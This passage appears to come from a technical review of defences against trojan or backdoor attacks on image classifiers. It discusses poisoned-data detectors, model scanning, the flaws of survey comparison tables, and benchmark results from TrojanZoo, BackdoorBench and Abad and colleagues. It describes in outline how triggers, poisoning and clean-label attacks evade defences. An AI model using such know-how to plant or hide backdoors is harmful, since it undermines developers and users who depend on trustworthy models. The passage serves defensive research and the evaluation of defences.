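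In one of Tran and colleagues' tests, an attacker added 250 poisoned images, and the network gave the attacker's label to 74.2% of triggered test images. The removal step missed 57 of the 250, but retraining still cut the attack success rate to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network that had never seen poisoned data. Clean accuracy rose from 92.27% to 92.64%.

The method also discards many clean images. If the developer assumes up to 500 poisoned images, it removes 750 from each of ten classes, so at least 7,000 of the 7,500 removed are clean. This did little harm with 50,000 clean images, but a developer with only a few hundred images per class could not spare that many.

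An attacker can also keep poisoned and clean images from separating. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images had features close to those of ordinary images in the target class. Spectral Signatures flagged 135 of 800 images. The 800 included 100 poisoned images, but the method flagged none of them for most of the class pairs tested.

*Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani, 2025) describes a newer detector that needs no separate set of clean images. The method trains very small networks, which can learn a simple trigger but do poorly on the real task. The images that such a network classifies most confidently are treated as suspect. The method then looks for pixels that strongly affect the network's output but vary little among the suspect images, as the pixels of a fixed trigger would. Finally, it pastes the recovered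 pattern onto images from other classes to check that the pattern changes how they are classified.

Aseervatham and colleagues compared their method with three others, poisoning 10% of the training data in every test. They scored the methods by F1, which combines the share of flagged examples that are poisoned with the share of poisoned examples that are flagged. When the attacker used BadNets patches with a single target class, SCAn, one of the three, scored 98.5% and the new method 99.2%. When the attacker poisoned every class, SCAn fell to 0% and the new method to 80.1%. The new method also performed poorly on faint triggers, scoring 0% on Tiny ImageNet when every class was poisoned with triggers blended in at 10% strength.

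ABL, another of the methods compared, averaged 62.5% over all the tests. That score is a poor measure of how well ABL hardens a network, because ABL doesn't need to find every poisoned example.

### Scanning a whole network

Wang and colleagues also use the Neural Cleanse search to decide whether a network has a trojan. The smallest patch for the attacker's class can't be larger than the trigger, so it should be unusually small compared with the patches for other classes. Suppose the patches for a sign classifier have a median size of 64 and typically deviate from it by 13. A class with a patch of size 16 is then (64 − 16)/13, or about 3.7, deviations below the median. The scan flags the network and identifies that class as the likely target.

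The scanner produces one verdict for the whole network. To score it, a tester runs it on a collection of networks, some with trojans and some without, and counts the correct verdicts.

### Who has to act on a flag

A hardened network needs no further decision once it is in use, but a detector is useful only if its flags lead to action. Xu and colleagues give the example of a drone that returns to base when it detects an adversarial input. A car might slow down and ask the driver to take over, since nobody has time to examine the flagged image. The operator of an online classifier can also block a customer who keeps submitting suspicious images, even if no attack has succeeded yet.

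A buyer can reject a network that a scan flags, but Wang and colleagues point out that a replacement may be hard to find, either because the task is unusual or because the buyer lacks the data to train another network. In that case, the buyer can repair the network or filter its inputs.

| Defence | What each decision concerns | Usual scores | Who acts on a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening | No flag | Attack success rate or robust accuracy, with clean accuracy | Nobody |
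| Input preprocessing | No flag | Accuracy on attacked and clean inputs | Nobody |
| Input detection | One input | True- and false-positive rates | The system or its operator, during use |
| Training-example detection | One example | Share of poisoned examples found, or F1 | The developer, before the final training |
| Model scanning | One network | Share of networks judged correctly | The buyer or developer, before deployment |

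TrojanZoo, a benchmark of trojan attacks and defences, scores these categories separately.

### Comparing a detector with a hardened network

Suppose 10,000 photographs reach a trojaned sign classifier and 10 of them carry the trigger. Without a defence, all 10 attacks succeed. The developer can add a detector with a 90% true-positive rate and a 5% false-positive rate, or replace the network with a hardened version that has a 10% attack success rate and a clean accuracy 6 percentage points lower.

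| Choice | Successful attacks | Effect on the 9,990 clean photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 10 | None |
| Detector | 1 | About 500 rejections |
| Hardened network | 1 | About 600 additional errors |

A rejection signals that there is no reliable answer, so the system can fall back on something else, whereas an error looks like any other answer and the car acts on it. If the classifier is 90% accurate and the false alarms fall at random, it would have misclassified about 50 of the 500 rejected photographs anyway.

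Both defences let one attack through, so the choice depends on whether the detector's 500 false rejections do more harm than the 600 errors left by preprocessing. The detector is better unless a rejection does more than 1.2 times as much harm as an error. It is probably the better choice in a car that can safely slow down, but may not be in a system with no fallback, where a rejected photograph is as useless as a misread one. If people review the flags, they will find only 9 real attacks among about 509 and may start to ignore the flags.

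The base rate, the share of inputs that carry a trigger, affects whether either defence is worth using. The detector rejects about 55 clean photographs for each attack it stops when 10 photographs carry a trigger, but one for every two attacks it stops when 1,000 do.

The base rate can also change which defence is better. Suppose the operator loosens the detector's threshold so that it catches 60% of triggered photographs and rejects 1% of clean ones. With 10 triggered photographs, the detector misses 4 attacks and rejects about 100 clean photographs. The hardened network stops 3 more attacks, but it makes about 600 errors on clean photographs, 500 more than the detector's rejections. With 1,000 triggered photographs, the hardened network stops 300 more attacks, and its errors on clean photographs exceed the detector's rejections by about 450. The detector is more attractive when attacks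 are rare, and the hardened network when they are common. The defender rarely knows the base rate, and the attacker can change it at any time.

F1 scores also depend on the base rate. A detector with a 90% true-positive rate and a 5% false-positive rate has an F1 score of 77% when one example in ten is poisoned, but only 3.5% when one in a thousand is. The 2025 scores for finding poisoned examples apply to a poisoning rate of 10% and could be much lower if an attacker poisoned a smaller share of the examples.

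Scores for detecting poisoned examples can't be converted into attack success rates without retraining the network. In one test, Tran and colleagues' method missed nearly a quarter of the poisoned images, yet retraining still removed almost all of the trojan's effect.

Model scanning concentrates the risk on fewer buyers. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of trojaned networks, buyers reject every network it flags, and each trojaned network would have received 10 triggered photographs. On average, one attack per trojaned network succeeds, the same as with the detector or the hardened network. But all 10 attacks succeed against the one buyer in ten whose trojaned network the scanner missed, while the other nine buyers suffer none.

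## What comparison tables in surveys record

Surveys of trojan defences often summarise dozens of methods in one table, with a row for each method and a column for each property. Most of the columns describe what a defence needs or which triggers it can handle, so the defence with the most ticks isn't necessarily the most effective. The few scores are hard to compare because they come from tests that used different data, attacks and networks.

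### The columns of four surveys

Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, compare 27 trojan defences in 12 columns. Four columns concern assumptions: access to the model, to poisoned data and to clean data, and whether the defender needs a "global reference", usually a threshold worked out by training other networks. Six concern scope. One of these asks whether the defence works on data other than images, and the other five cover variants of the attack:

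- several triggers that lead to the same label
- several triggers that lead to different labels
- triggers of different sizes, shapes and positions
- transparent triggers
- triggers that work only on images from certain classes

The remaining two columns rate the computing resources and the expertise that the defender needs. No column gives an attack success rate or any other measure of effectiveness.

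*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) has a separate table for each group of defences. The table of defences that act on inputs covers only six methods but includes scores. It reports a true-positive rate and a true-negative rate (the share of clean inputs correctly let through) for detectors, and an attack success rate and a clean accuracy for methods that remove triggers. Other columns list the datasets, the access and clean data required, and what the method assumes about the trigger.

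The table in Wang, Hassan and Akhtar (2022), *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning*, is an index that sorts papers by type and subtype and gives their reference numbers. It does not record the papers' assumptions, overhead or results.

*A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) rates each family of attack "Easy" or "Difficult" to defend against in one column of a table. It rates hardware trojans as easy, but a second table lists "Hard to detect" among their advantages. Both entries can be true, because the second table adds that a user can avoid these trojans by running redundant devices from different sources, which the user could do without detecting anything. A one-word grade doesn't specify which kind of defence it refers to.

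| Survey table | Assumptions | Scope | Cost | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 27 defences | Access to model, poisoned data and clean data; global reference | Data types; five attack variants | Computing resources; expertise | None |
| Guo and colleagues, 6 input defences | Access to model; clean data; properties of the trigger | Datasets used in tests | None | Detection and removal scores |
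| Wang and colleagues, index of papers | None | Type of defence | None | None |
| Jin and colleagues, 5 families of attack | What the attack relies on | How universal the attack is | Difficulty of attacking | "Easy" or "Difficult" to defend against |

Survey tables may record the same limit on a defence as an assumption or as part of its scope. SentiNet, a detector that looks for the image region that most influences the network's answer, works only if the trigger is small and has recognisable edges. Guo and colleagues list this as a working assumption, while Gao and colleagues cover trigger size under scope. A reader who scans only the columns on requirements would therefore miss the size limit in Gao and colleagues' table.

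### Where the entries come from

The entries in the four tables come from a method's definition, its inventors' claims, or the claims of people promoting a rival method. None of the tables reports tests that the surveyors ran themselves.

Entries about assumptions mostly follow from how a method works, so a reader can check them. For instance, Spectral Signatures needs the training data because it scores training examples. Surveyors can still get such entries wrong. Wang and colleagues list Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) under trigger detection and describe it as a way to erase triggers from inputs. NAD does neither; it fine-tunes a student network on clean images, as they explain in their next sentence.

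A more serious case is Neural Cleanse, which Gao and colleagues rate as "Black-Box", a term that normally means the defender doesn't need the model's weights. But the search for a small trigger usually follows gradients computed from the weights, and the repair changes the weights. Perhaps the rating means only that the scan doesn't examine individual neurons. A company that rents its road-sign classifier without access to the weights could rely on this rating and choose a method it cannot run.

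Guo and colleagues take the scores in their table from the methods' inventors. The table lists a true-positive rate of 96% to 100% for STRIP, a detector that blends each input with clean photographs, and 79% for a detector that compares the suspect network with a second one trained on clean data. STRIP's inventors tested it on digits, small photographs and traffic signs, whereas the 79% comes from a dataset of clothing images. STRIP may well be the better detector, but that can't be established by comparing scores from different datasets.

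Copied scores can also hide how much accuracy a defence loses. A method called Suppression makes 22 noisy copies of each input, classifies them all and takes a vote. Guo and colleagues list its clean accuracy as 90% to 100% across handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, while Gao and colleagues describe its effect on clean accuracy as close to unacceptable. Both could be right, because a digit classifier that drops from 99% to 90% would still be within that range but would make ten times as many errors. Guo and colleagues' table wouldn't show the drop because it has no column for accuracy before the defence.

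The two surveys also report Suppression's success differently. According to Gao and colleagues, it restored the correct label for around 90% of triggered digits and 50% of triggered CIFAR-10 images. Guo and colleagues list attack success rates of 10% and 50%. These figures are consistent only if every image the method failed to restore still got the attacker's label. If some got another wrong label, the attack success rate would be lower than the table shows.

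Many of the negative entries are based on papers that introduced competing defences. Gao and colleagues mark Neural Cleanse, SentiNet, STRIP and Activation Clustering as unsuited to triggers that work only on certain classes, and for all four they cite the paper that introduced SCAn, another defence. They also write that fine-pruning substantially lowers accuracy, citing the paper that introduced Neural Cleanse, although the original tests of fine-pruning showed almost no loss of accuracy.

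A rival's negative result is useful because inventors seldom look for the conditions under which their own method fails. But rivals also have less reason to tune the method they are criticising. Fine-pruning's inventors and their rivals tested it on different networks, and how much of a network can be pruned without harm depends on its size. A table entry that reports only one side's result hides this dependence.

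### Why two surveys disagree about STRIP

Gao and colleagues rate STRIP's demand for computing resources as "Low". Guo and colleagues call its complexity "pretty large", because checking an input takes more than six times as long as classifying it.

The surveys compare STRIP with different things. The 27 defences in the 2020 table include one, rated "Very High", that trains 2,048 clean and 2,048 trojaned networks before it can judge a new one. On that scale, a few extra classifications per input add little computation. Guo and colleagues compare STRIP with the undefended classifier, which matters more to a car maker whose system has to react in time. Their figure also depends on how many blends are used per photograph. With only ten, as in the inventors' traffic-sign test, the whole process takes about 2.3 times as long as classification alone.

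The same mismatch occurs with two other methods that Gao and colleagues rate as "Low". According to Guo and colleagues, SentiNet takes three times as long as ordinary classification and Suppression more than 23 times as long, so the same rating covers defences whose running times differ by a factor of nearly eight. With Suppression, a classification that normally takes 5 milliseconds would take over 100. That delay would probably be acceptable in an online service but might not be in a moving car.

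Yansong Gao, the first author of the 2020 review, also led the work on STRIP, the only one of the 27 defences that the review rates as needing no expertise in machine learning. This overlap is a reason to check the review's ratings of STRIP against other sources. It probably doesn't explain STRIP's cost rating, since SentiNet and Suppression got the same one.

The surveys also disagree about Februus, which removes a suspicious region from an image and has a generative network repaint it. Gao and colleagues mark clean data as at least partly necessary, but Guo and colleagues say the method needs none. They probably disagree because the repainting network first has to learn from a set of images. The answer depends on whether those images count as clean data, and a yes-or-no column can't record that.

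### The tests behind the entries

Survey writers can copy only what papers report. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers and counted what each one tested and reported. The papers date from 2018 to 2025, and all but two appeared at nine leading conferences on AI and security.

| What the papers did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Proposed a defence that works after training | Nearly 60% |
| Proposed a defence that works during training | 33% |
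| Published source code | About 80% |
| Tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 | Over 73% |
| Tested on ImageNet-1K | About 20% |
| Considered an attacker who knows the defence | About 58% |
| Reported how long the defence takes to run | About 5% |
| Reported how stealthy the attacks were | 9 papers, or about 5% |

The low reporting rate for running time is the most damaging to survey tables. If about one paper in twenty reports how long its defence takes, surveyors who rate every method's running time must estimate most of the entries from descriptions of the procedures. Words such as "Low" and "Medium" suit such estimates, but readers can easily mistake them for rounded measurements.

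Entries about scope also rest on few tests. A typical paper used three datasets, one to three types of network, and one to five attacks. The newest of the five most common attacks dates from 2021. A tick for "transparent triggers" may therefore mean that the defence stopped one faint overlay on CIFAR-10. It is weak evidence that the defence works against a trigger designed last year, or on a classifier with a thousand classes.

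Abad and colleagues also sorted 160 defences by whether their inventors had tested them on one kind of data, such as images, or on several. Only 20 had been tested on several, and 14 of those (70%) worked on the network's parameters, compared with 44.3% of the other 140. Abad and colleagues suggest that access to the parameters makes it easier to design a defence that works across kinds of data. That is plausible, but 14 defences is a small number, and the inventors of other methods may not have tried them on more than one kind of data.

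Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that researchers "almost never" test defences against attackers who know about them. Their own count contradicts this and is the better guide. About 58% of the papers consider such an attacker, with 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. But this criterion is easy to meet, since a defence's inventors usually choose the attack themselves, and a tick for it doesn't mean that the defence survived.

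Abad and colleagues give two versions of the figure for MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the introduction, they write that over 73% of the defences were "evaluated on" one of these datasets, but in the conclusion they write that 73% "evaluate only on" them. The first version is more likely to be correct, because they also report that most defences were tested on three datasets, which must include at least one besides these two.

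Most of the papers do not discuss how the defence affects a network that has no trojan. This is a serious gap for a hardening method, because a company that hardens every network it downloads will mostly be hardening clean ones. A survey can't fill in a column on harm to clean networks if the papers never measured it.

### How the choice of columns can decide the winner

Abad and colleagues compare their review with five earlier works in a table with ten columns: metrics, datasets, models, poisoning, categorisation, triggers, domains, tasks, execution time and adaptive attackers. Only their own review has a tick in every column.

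The table's columns match what Abad and colleagues set out to study, which is how researchers evaluate defences. They note that the five earlier works cover both attacks and defences, while theirs covers only defences. A column for "reviews attack methods" would therefore have a tick for each of the five and a blank for theirs. A column for "includes journal papers" would also leave theirs blank, because they excluded journals, and would have a tick for any earlier work that includes them. They are open about these limits, and their review is probably the most thorough of the six on how defences are evaluated, but the table can't show that it is the best survey overall.

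Some of the blanks may also be wrong. According to the text, earlier surveys cover trigger types and domains, but the table appears to leave both columns empty for all five surveys. One of the five is a review led by Gao, very likely the 2020 one with five columns on attack variants.

The same thing can happen when a table compares defences. The one below compares STRIP with I-BAU, which repairs a network by unlearning a trigger.

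| Defence | Works without the weights | Leaves the answers to accepted inputs unchanged | Adds no delay to each input | Can return a correct answer for a triggered input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| I-BAU | | | ✓ | ✓ |

With all four columns, STRIP and I-BAU have two ticks each. If the surveyor drops the column on triggered inputs, STRIP still has two ticks but I-BAU has only one. Dropping the column on unchanged answers instead reverses the result. Every entry is correct in both versions, and all four properties are desirable.

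Splitting a column has a similar effect. If a surveyor replaces "works without the weights" with three columns, for working without the weights, without the architecture and without the training settings, STRIP gets two more ticks, though nobody has learned anything new about it. In the table by Gao and colleagues, the variants of the attack take up five columns and the need for clean data takes up one, so anyone who counted entries would give the variants five times the weight.

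A little algebra shows when this matters. Let tⱼ be 1 if a defence has a tick in column *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and let wⱼ be the importance of that column to a particular user. The defence's score is then

S = Σⱼ wⱼ · tⱼ

Counting ticks amounts to setting every weight wⱼ to 1. If one defence has every tick that another has, and at least one more, it scores at least as high under any non-negative weights, so the table does rank the two. But if each has a tick that the other lacks, as with STRIP and I-BAU, their order depends on the weights. Ticks therefore give only a partial order, which leaves many pairs of defences unranked. Adding a column can also undo an existing ranking, as "reviews attack methods" would in the table of surveys.

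Blanks make even the partial order less reliable, because a blank may mean that the defence failed, that nobody tested it, or that the question doesn't apply. Suppose one defence has three ticks and two blanks, and another has four ticks and one blank that records a failure. If the first defence's blanks mean "not tested", testing could leave it with anywhere from three to five ticks, so it could turn out better or worse than the second.

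Gao and colleagues partly solve this problem by using a dash where a paper doesn't give the information and an open circle for "inapplicable or unnecessary". Guo and colleagues write "N/A" for detectors that don't attempt removal, where it is accurate, but also for methods whose developers didn't report a detection score, where it isn't.

In the table by Gao and colleagues, a filled circle means "applicable or necessary", so it can mark either a strength or a drawback. Under transparent triggers it means that the defence can handle them, but under clean data it means that the defender has to supply some. A reader who counts filled circles would therefore rate a defence higher for requiring more.

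### Using a table to rule defences out

These tables are much more useful for eliminating defences than for ranking them. A user who cannot meet a requirement can rule out every method that has it, however many ticks the method has elsewhere. The choice of columns also matters less for elimination than for ranking, because an extra column of requirements may rule out more methods but can't make an excluded one usable.

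Some defences are ruled out for reasons that are not obvious. Gao and colleagues point out that Neural Cleanse needs more than two classes, because it works by comparing classes. That rules it out for a malware detector that only separates harmful files from harmless ones. A company that outsourced its training because it lacked computing power is also unlikely to use a defence that requires training thousands of networks to check one.

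Suppose a company rents its road-sign classifier and has no photographs that it trusts to be clean. The table of six input defences by Guo and colleagues lets it narrow the choice quickly:

1. The company has no access to the weights, which rules out SentiNet, Februus and a third method that needs the network's internal values.
2. It has no clean photographs, which rules out STRIP and the detector that trains a second network.
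3. Only Suppression remains.

The company has learned something useful in a few minutes without having to trust any of the scores. The table also shows which requirement would be worth the effort to meet, since STRIP becomes an option again if the company can collect a hundred clean photographs.

The table doesn't show that the remaining method is good enough. Suppression still let half of the attacks on CIFAR-10 succeed, and it assumes that the trigger covers only a few pixels. Gao and colleagues note that the method's inventors used triggers of at most five pixels on handwritten digits. A yellow square on a stop sign could easily cover more, so the company would have to test the method on its own photographs before relying on it.

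## Benchmarks that run many defences under the same conditions

A benchmark avoids much of the trouble with survey tables by running every defence on the same networks and trojans. Its scores still depend on the test conditions its developers chose, and changing those conditions can move a trojan defence from near the top of the ranking to near the bottom.

### TrojanZoo's separate scores

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built TrojanZoo, which they describe as the first open platform for testing trojan attacks and defences together. By early 2022 it included 8 attacks and 14 defences, all for image classifiers. They scored four categories of defence separately because their aims differ. For example, a scanner that only inspects a network does not directly affect the network's clean accuracy.

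| Category | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Input reformation (altering each input) | Fall in attack success rate; fall in clean accuracy |
| Model sanitisation (repairing a network without checking it for a trojan) | Fall in attack success rate; fall in clean accuracy |
| Input filtering (flagging triggered inputs) | True-positive rate at a 5% false-positive rate |
| Model inspection (scanning a network) | How far the target class stands out; overlap between the recovered trigger and the real one |

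The main tests used CIFAR-10 and a network with a clean accuracy of about 95%. The next table gives the results for defences in the first two categories against BadNets and against IMC, an attack that optimises the trigger and the network's weights together.

| Defence | BadNets success rate left | IMC success rate left | Clean accuracy lost, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 100.0% | – |
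| Randomised smoothing | 92.8% | 100.0% | 0.3 to 0.6 points |
| Shrinking and enlarging the image | 91.1% | 99.8% | 4.0 to 4.9 points |
| Manifold projection (rebuilding the image with an autoencoder) | 87.3% | 84.0% | 10.8 to 11.9 points |
| Fine-pruning | 10.4% | 73.1% | At most 0.4 points |
| Adversarial retraining | 10.1% | 10.3% | 10.4 to 11.4 points |

Pang and colleagues conclude that manifold projection and adversarial retraining seem to work against all the attacks but lower clean accuracy by over 10 points. Their figures show protection against all the attacks only for adversarial retraining, which reduced every attack's success rate to about 10% or less, roughly what guessing among ten classes would give. With manifold projection, six of the eight attacks still had success rates above 50%.

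Adversarial retraining did well in TrojanZoo, although Gao and colleagues had found that patch triggers survived adversarial training. Their tests trained networks from scratch on poisoned data, while TrojanZoo's retraining starts from an already trained network.

In TrojanZoo, STRIP's blending test also did much worse against BadNets than it had in its inventors' main tests, where it caught every triggered image. At a 5% false-positive rate, it caught 99% of IMC's triggered images but only 7% of those from BadNets, barely better than flagging images at random. This is probably because IMC's triggers dominate a blended image, while these BadNets triggers did not.

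### BackdoorBench and a learning rate that never fell

The extended 2024 version of *BackdoorBench* is much larger, with 20 attacks, 32 defences, 4 datasets, 4 networks and 5 poisoning rates. It uses a common protocol for data preparation, attacks, defences and scoring. It reports 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence, less than a quarter of the 51,200 possible combinations, although some of those combinations make no sense.

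The benchmark leaves out methods that were hard to reproduce, including some that gave different results when run again with the same settings, so a survey of the whole field would probably find less consistent results.

*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) reports a problem with how BackdoorBench measures how much a defence lowers accuracy. The benchmark compares a trojaned network's clean accuracy before and after the repair. The difference depends on how well the network was originally trained, and for three attacks, including WaNet, the training was incomplete.

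Training normally lowers the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, over time. BackdoorBench trains most trojaned networks for 100 epochs with a rate that falls smoothly. For the three attacks, the first scheduled reduction comes at epoch 100, after training has ended, so the rate never falls. The original attacks ran for 600 to 1,000 epochs, and BackdoorBench shortened the training but kept the old schedule.

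To test whether this mattered, Xu and colleagues swapped the schedules of WaNet and BadNets. They measured the effect on "twins", networks trained in the same way but with at most ten poisoned images, too few to plant a working trojan. The table averages the results of fine-tuning, fine-pruning and Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), which repairs a network by training it to match a fine-tuned copy of itself.

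| Training recipe | Learning rate | Twin's accuracy before repair | Change after repair | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, as shipped | Constant | 91.50% | +1.84 points | 93.3% |
| WaNet, swapped | Falling | 94.18% | −0.78 points | 93.4% |
| BadNets, as shipped | Falling | 93.71% | −0.50 points | 93.2% |
| BadNets, swapped | Constant | 91.09% | +2.08 points | 93.2% |

The repairs brought every network to about the same accuracy, so they appeared to improve the poorly trained networks and harm the others. Swapping only the schedule reversed the result for both attacks, which is strong evidence that the schedule was the cause.

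Defences against a single attack can still be ranked, since they all start from the same network, but the problem affects comparisons between attacks and claims that a repair doesn't reduce accuracy. Xu and colleagues read 48 papers on defences and found two whose claims of this kind depended decisively on the affected results. They also point out that the original BackdoorBench paper disclosed the schedules, and that someone who received such a network in practice would benefit from fine-tuning it.

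The twins also show how much a defence harms a network that has no trojan. In the BadNets tests, fine-tuning lowered a twin's accuracy by 0.13 points and I-BAU lowered it by 5.70. ABL, which unlearns the training examples that a network learns fastest, ruined 41 of the 50 twins across several attacks.

### 2,798 runs on three datasets

Abad and colleagues tested whether defences work beyond the small datasets researchers usually develop them on. They used MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs. They tested three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), and ran every defence with the default settings in its published code.

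The five attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor (which uses a universal perturbation as its trigger) and Narcissus (a clean-label attack). The poisoning rates were 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, and some runs had no poisoning. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time. This count excludes timeouts and the tests of two scanners, Neural Cleanse and Unicorn.

The table gives averages at a poisoning rate of 1%.

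| Defence | CIFAR-100: attack success | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K: attack success | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 33.2% | 64.5% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| PDB | 36.7% | 64.8% | Timed out | Timed out |
| Trap and Replace | 18.1% | 55.2% | 2.9% | 14.6% |
| I-BAU | 24.6% | 40.2% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Metasift | 22.7% | 12.3% | 0.2% | 70.8% |
| Spectral Signatures | 63.5% | 57.9% | 84.6% | 16.0% |
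| BadExpert | 73.9% | 82.1% | 57.3% | 76.8% |

On average, NAD and PDB offered the best compromise between accuracy and protection on CIFAR-100, though still a poor one. Both cut the attack success rate of simple added triggers to 1% or less but did badly against Narcissus. Trap and Replace depended more on the network, leaving an attack success rate of about 7% on DenseNet-121 and about 51% on the vision transformer.

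On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift both kept the network accurate and stopped the attacks. It tries to pick a clean subset of the poisoned training data before training begins. But on CIFAR-100, it left networks with an accuracy of about 12%, even when the data was clean. This may be because CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so a small subset may leave too few to learn from.

On ImageNet-1K, NAD had an attack success rate of 50% even without any poisoning. Its clean accuracy was 0.1%, which suggests that NAD had left the networks giving every photograph the same label, since such a network is right once in a thousand times. Its attack success rate is 100% if that label is the attacker's and 0% if it isn't, so an average of 50% would mean that half the networks gave the attacker's label. At another poisoning rate the average was 42.9%, or three in seven, which fits the same explanation.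 I-BAU's near-zero attack success rate isn't evidence of protection, because its clean accuracy was only 2.1%.

Detectors are harder to judge from this table. BadExpert flags triggered inputs and leaves the network unchanged, so its clean accuracy should be high. Abad and colleagues attribute the high attack success rates of filtering methods to the trojan staying active on the inputs that get through. If they counted only those inputs, the attack success rate could be 100% even for a filter that stopped nine in ten triggered photographs. TrojanZoo's separate scores avoid this ambiguity.

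Average attack success rates at different poisoning rates are also hard to compare, because they don't always cover the same attacks. Because Narcissus is a clean-label attack, it can't poison more than 1% of CIFAR-100, so the averages at 5% and 20% must leave it out. With NAD, the average on CIFAR-100 fell from 33.2% at 1% poisoning to 20.5% at 5%, but much of that drop may come from leaving out Narcissus, the hardest attack, rather than from heavier poisoning making the trojan easier to remove. With Spectral Signatures, the success rate rose from 41.4% at the lowest poisoning rate to 95.3% at the highest.

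Some attacks had low success rates even without a defence. On MNIST, Narcissus succeeded less than 0.2% of the time. On CIFAR-100, WaNet succeeded between 34% and 48% of the time, depending on the network, so a defence that leaves its success rate at 40% may have had no effect.

To see how much results vary by chance, Abad and colleagues ran one configuration ten times, using BadNets at a 0.5% poisoning rate with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half. A ranking based on a single run could therefore put two defences in the wrong order.

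All the experiments were on images, and they tested about 15 of the 183 defences they had reviewed, which they concede could look like cherry-picking. They also write that using default settings probably made several defences look worse than they are. Default settings are reasonable for a comparison, because a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tune a defence against it. But any developer would notice that clean accuracy had fallen to 0.1% and change the settings. The ImageNet results therefore show that the defaults don't transfer to ImageNet, but not that the methods can't work there.

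### A consistency score that a ruined network can win

Abad and colleagues also measured how much each defence's attack success rate varied between datasets. For one experiment *e*, such as a particular attack, network and poisoning rate, let ASRᵢ be the success rate left on dataset *i* and μ the average over all the datasets. Their Mean Absolute Difference Score (MADS) is

MADS = (1 / (EX · |D|)) · Σₑ Σᵢ | ASRₑ,ᵢ − μₑ |

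where EX is the number of experiments and |D| is the number of datasets. A low score means that the defence left similar success rates on every dataset.

If a defence leaves attack success rates of 5% on MNIST, 20% on CIFAR-100 and 35% on ImageNet-1K, the average is 20%. The rates differ from that average by 15, 0 and 15 percentage points, and the mean of these differences gives a score of 10. A defence that ruins every network, so that it always answers "warning sign" rather than the label the attacker wants, reduces the success rate to 0% on all three datasets and gets a perfect score of 0. Doing nothing about a trojan that always works also scores 0, because the success rate is 100% on all three.

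In the experiments, only Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB had MADS scores near zero. The first two had lost most or nearly all of their clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K, and PDB had failed to finish there. Abad and colleagues acknowledge this. MADS measures only consistency, so it is useful for choosing between defences that have already achieved a low attack success rate and kept the network accurate.

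### NAD in several tests

Researchers have tested NAD often enough to show how much the test conditions affect its results. Li and colleagues invented NAD, and the table compares their result with later ones.

| Who ran the test | Data | Attacks | Attack success after NAD | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Small photographs and traffic signs | Six | 7.22% | Fell by 2.66 points |
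| Gao and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Seven, at 1% or 5% poisoning | 7.77% | Fell by 6.21 points |
| Gao and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | Seven, at 0.5% to 5% | 20.80% | Fell by 14.09 points |
| Xu and colleagues, using BackdoorBench | CIFAR-10 | BadNets, at 10% | 1.4% | – |
| Xu and colleagues, using their own set-up | CIFAR-10 | BadNets, at 5% | 48% | – |
| Abad and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | Five, at 0.5% to 20% | 20.5% to 33.2% | 61.8% to 65.1% after repair |
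| Abad and colleagues | ImageNet-1K | Same range of rates | 42.9% to 50.0% | 0.1% after repair |

Gao and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, a form of adversarial training, but when they tested NAD on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was close to the one its inventors reported. This suggests that they treated NAD fairly, although it reduced accuracy more in their tests. They kept the original settings except for the learning rate, which they set to 0.01 for more stable results.

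Part of the difference comes from the dataset. Gao and colleagues used much the same procedure on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-100 the attack success rate after NAD was nearly three times as high, and NAD reduced accuracy by more than twice as much. This is probably partly because NAD's usual clean set, 5% of the training data, contains about 250 images per class on CIFAR-10 but only 25 on CIFAR-100.

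The trigger can matter even more than the dataset. Gao and colleagues tested NAD on CIFAR-100 against two BadNets triggers of 2 × 2 pixels. After the defence, the attack success rate was 6.34% with a checkerboard pattern and 66.89% with a random one. Tao and colleagues found that DECK outperformed NAD, among other defences, on whole-image trojans.

The effect of the poisoning rate is harder to isolate. Xu and colleagues report two results for the same kind of attack on the same dataset, both with BackdoorBench's NAD settings. The attack's success rate was 1.4% in one and 48% in the other, but the poisoning rate, the version of the network and the training set-up all differed. Xu and colleagues rightly decline to compare the two results directly. The gap does show that NAD's settings alone don't determine how well it works.

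Tuning probably accounts for some of the rest. Li and colleagues tuned NAD to each attack, while Abad and colleagues used one default everywhere.

Researchers can also change a rival method more than a reader would notice. When Gao and colleagues tested ABL on CIFAR-10, its attack success rates ranged from 0% to 98.83% and averaged 61.16%, although its inventors had reported rates close to random guessing. Gao and colleagues had in effect simplified ABL by setting its loss threshold γ to 0 instead of 0.5, because this helped it to find poisoned examples. ABL flips the sign only of losses below γ, and losses are never negative, so this change switches off the step meant to separate poisoned examples from clean ones.

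Results for ABL on clean data conflict as well. In the BackdoorBench tests, it ruined most of the nearly clean networks. In Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-100 runs without poisoning, average accuracy with ABL was 79.9%, the same as with no defence. ABL seems to have barely changed those networks, perhaps because the code or settings differed.

### RobustBench's fixed attack

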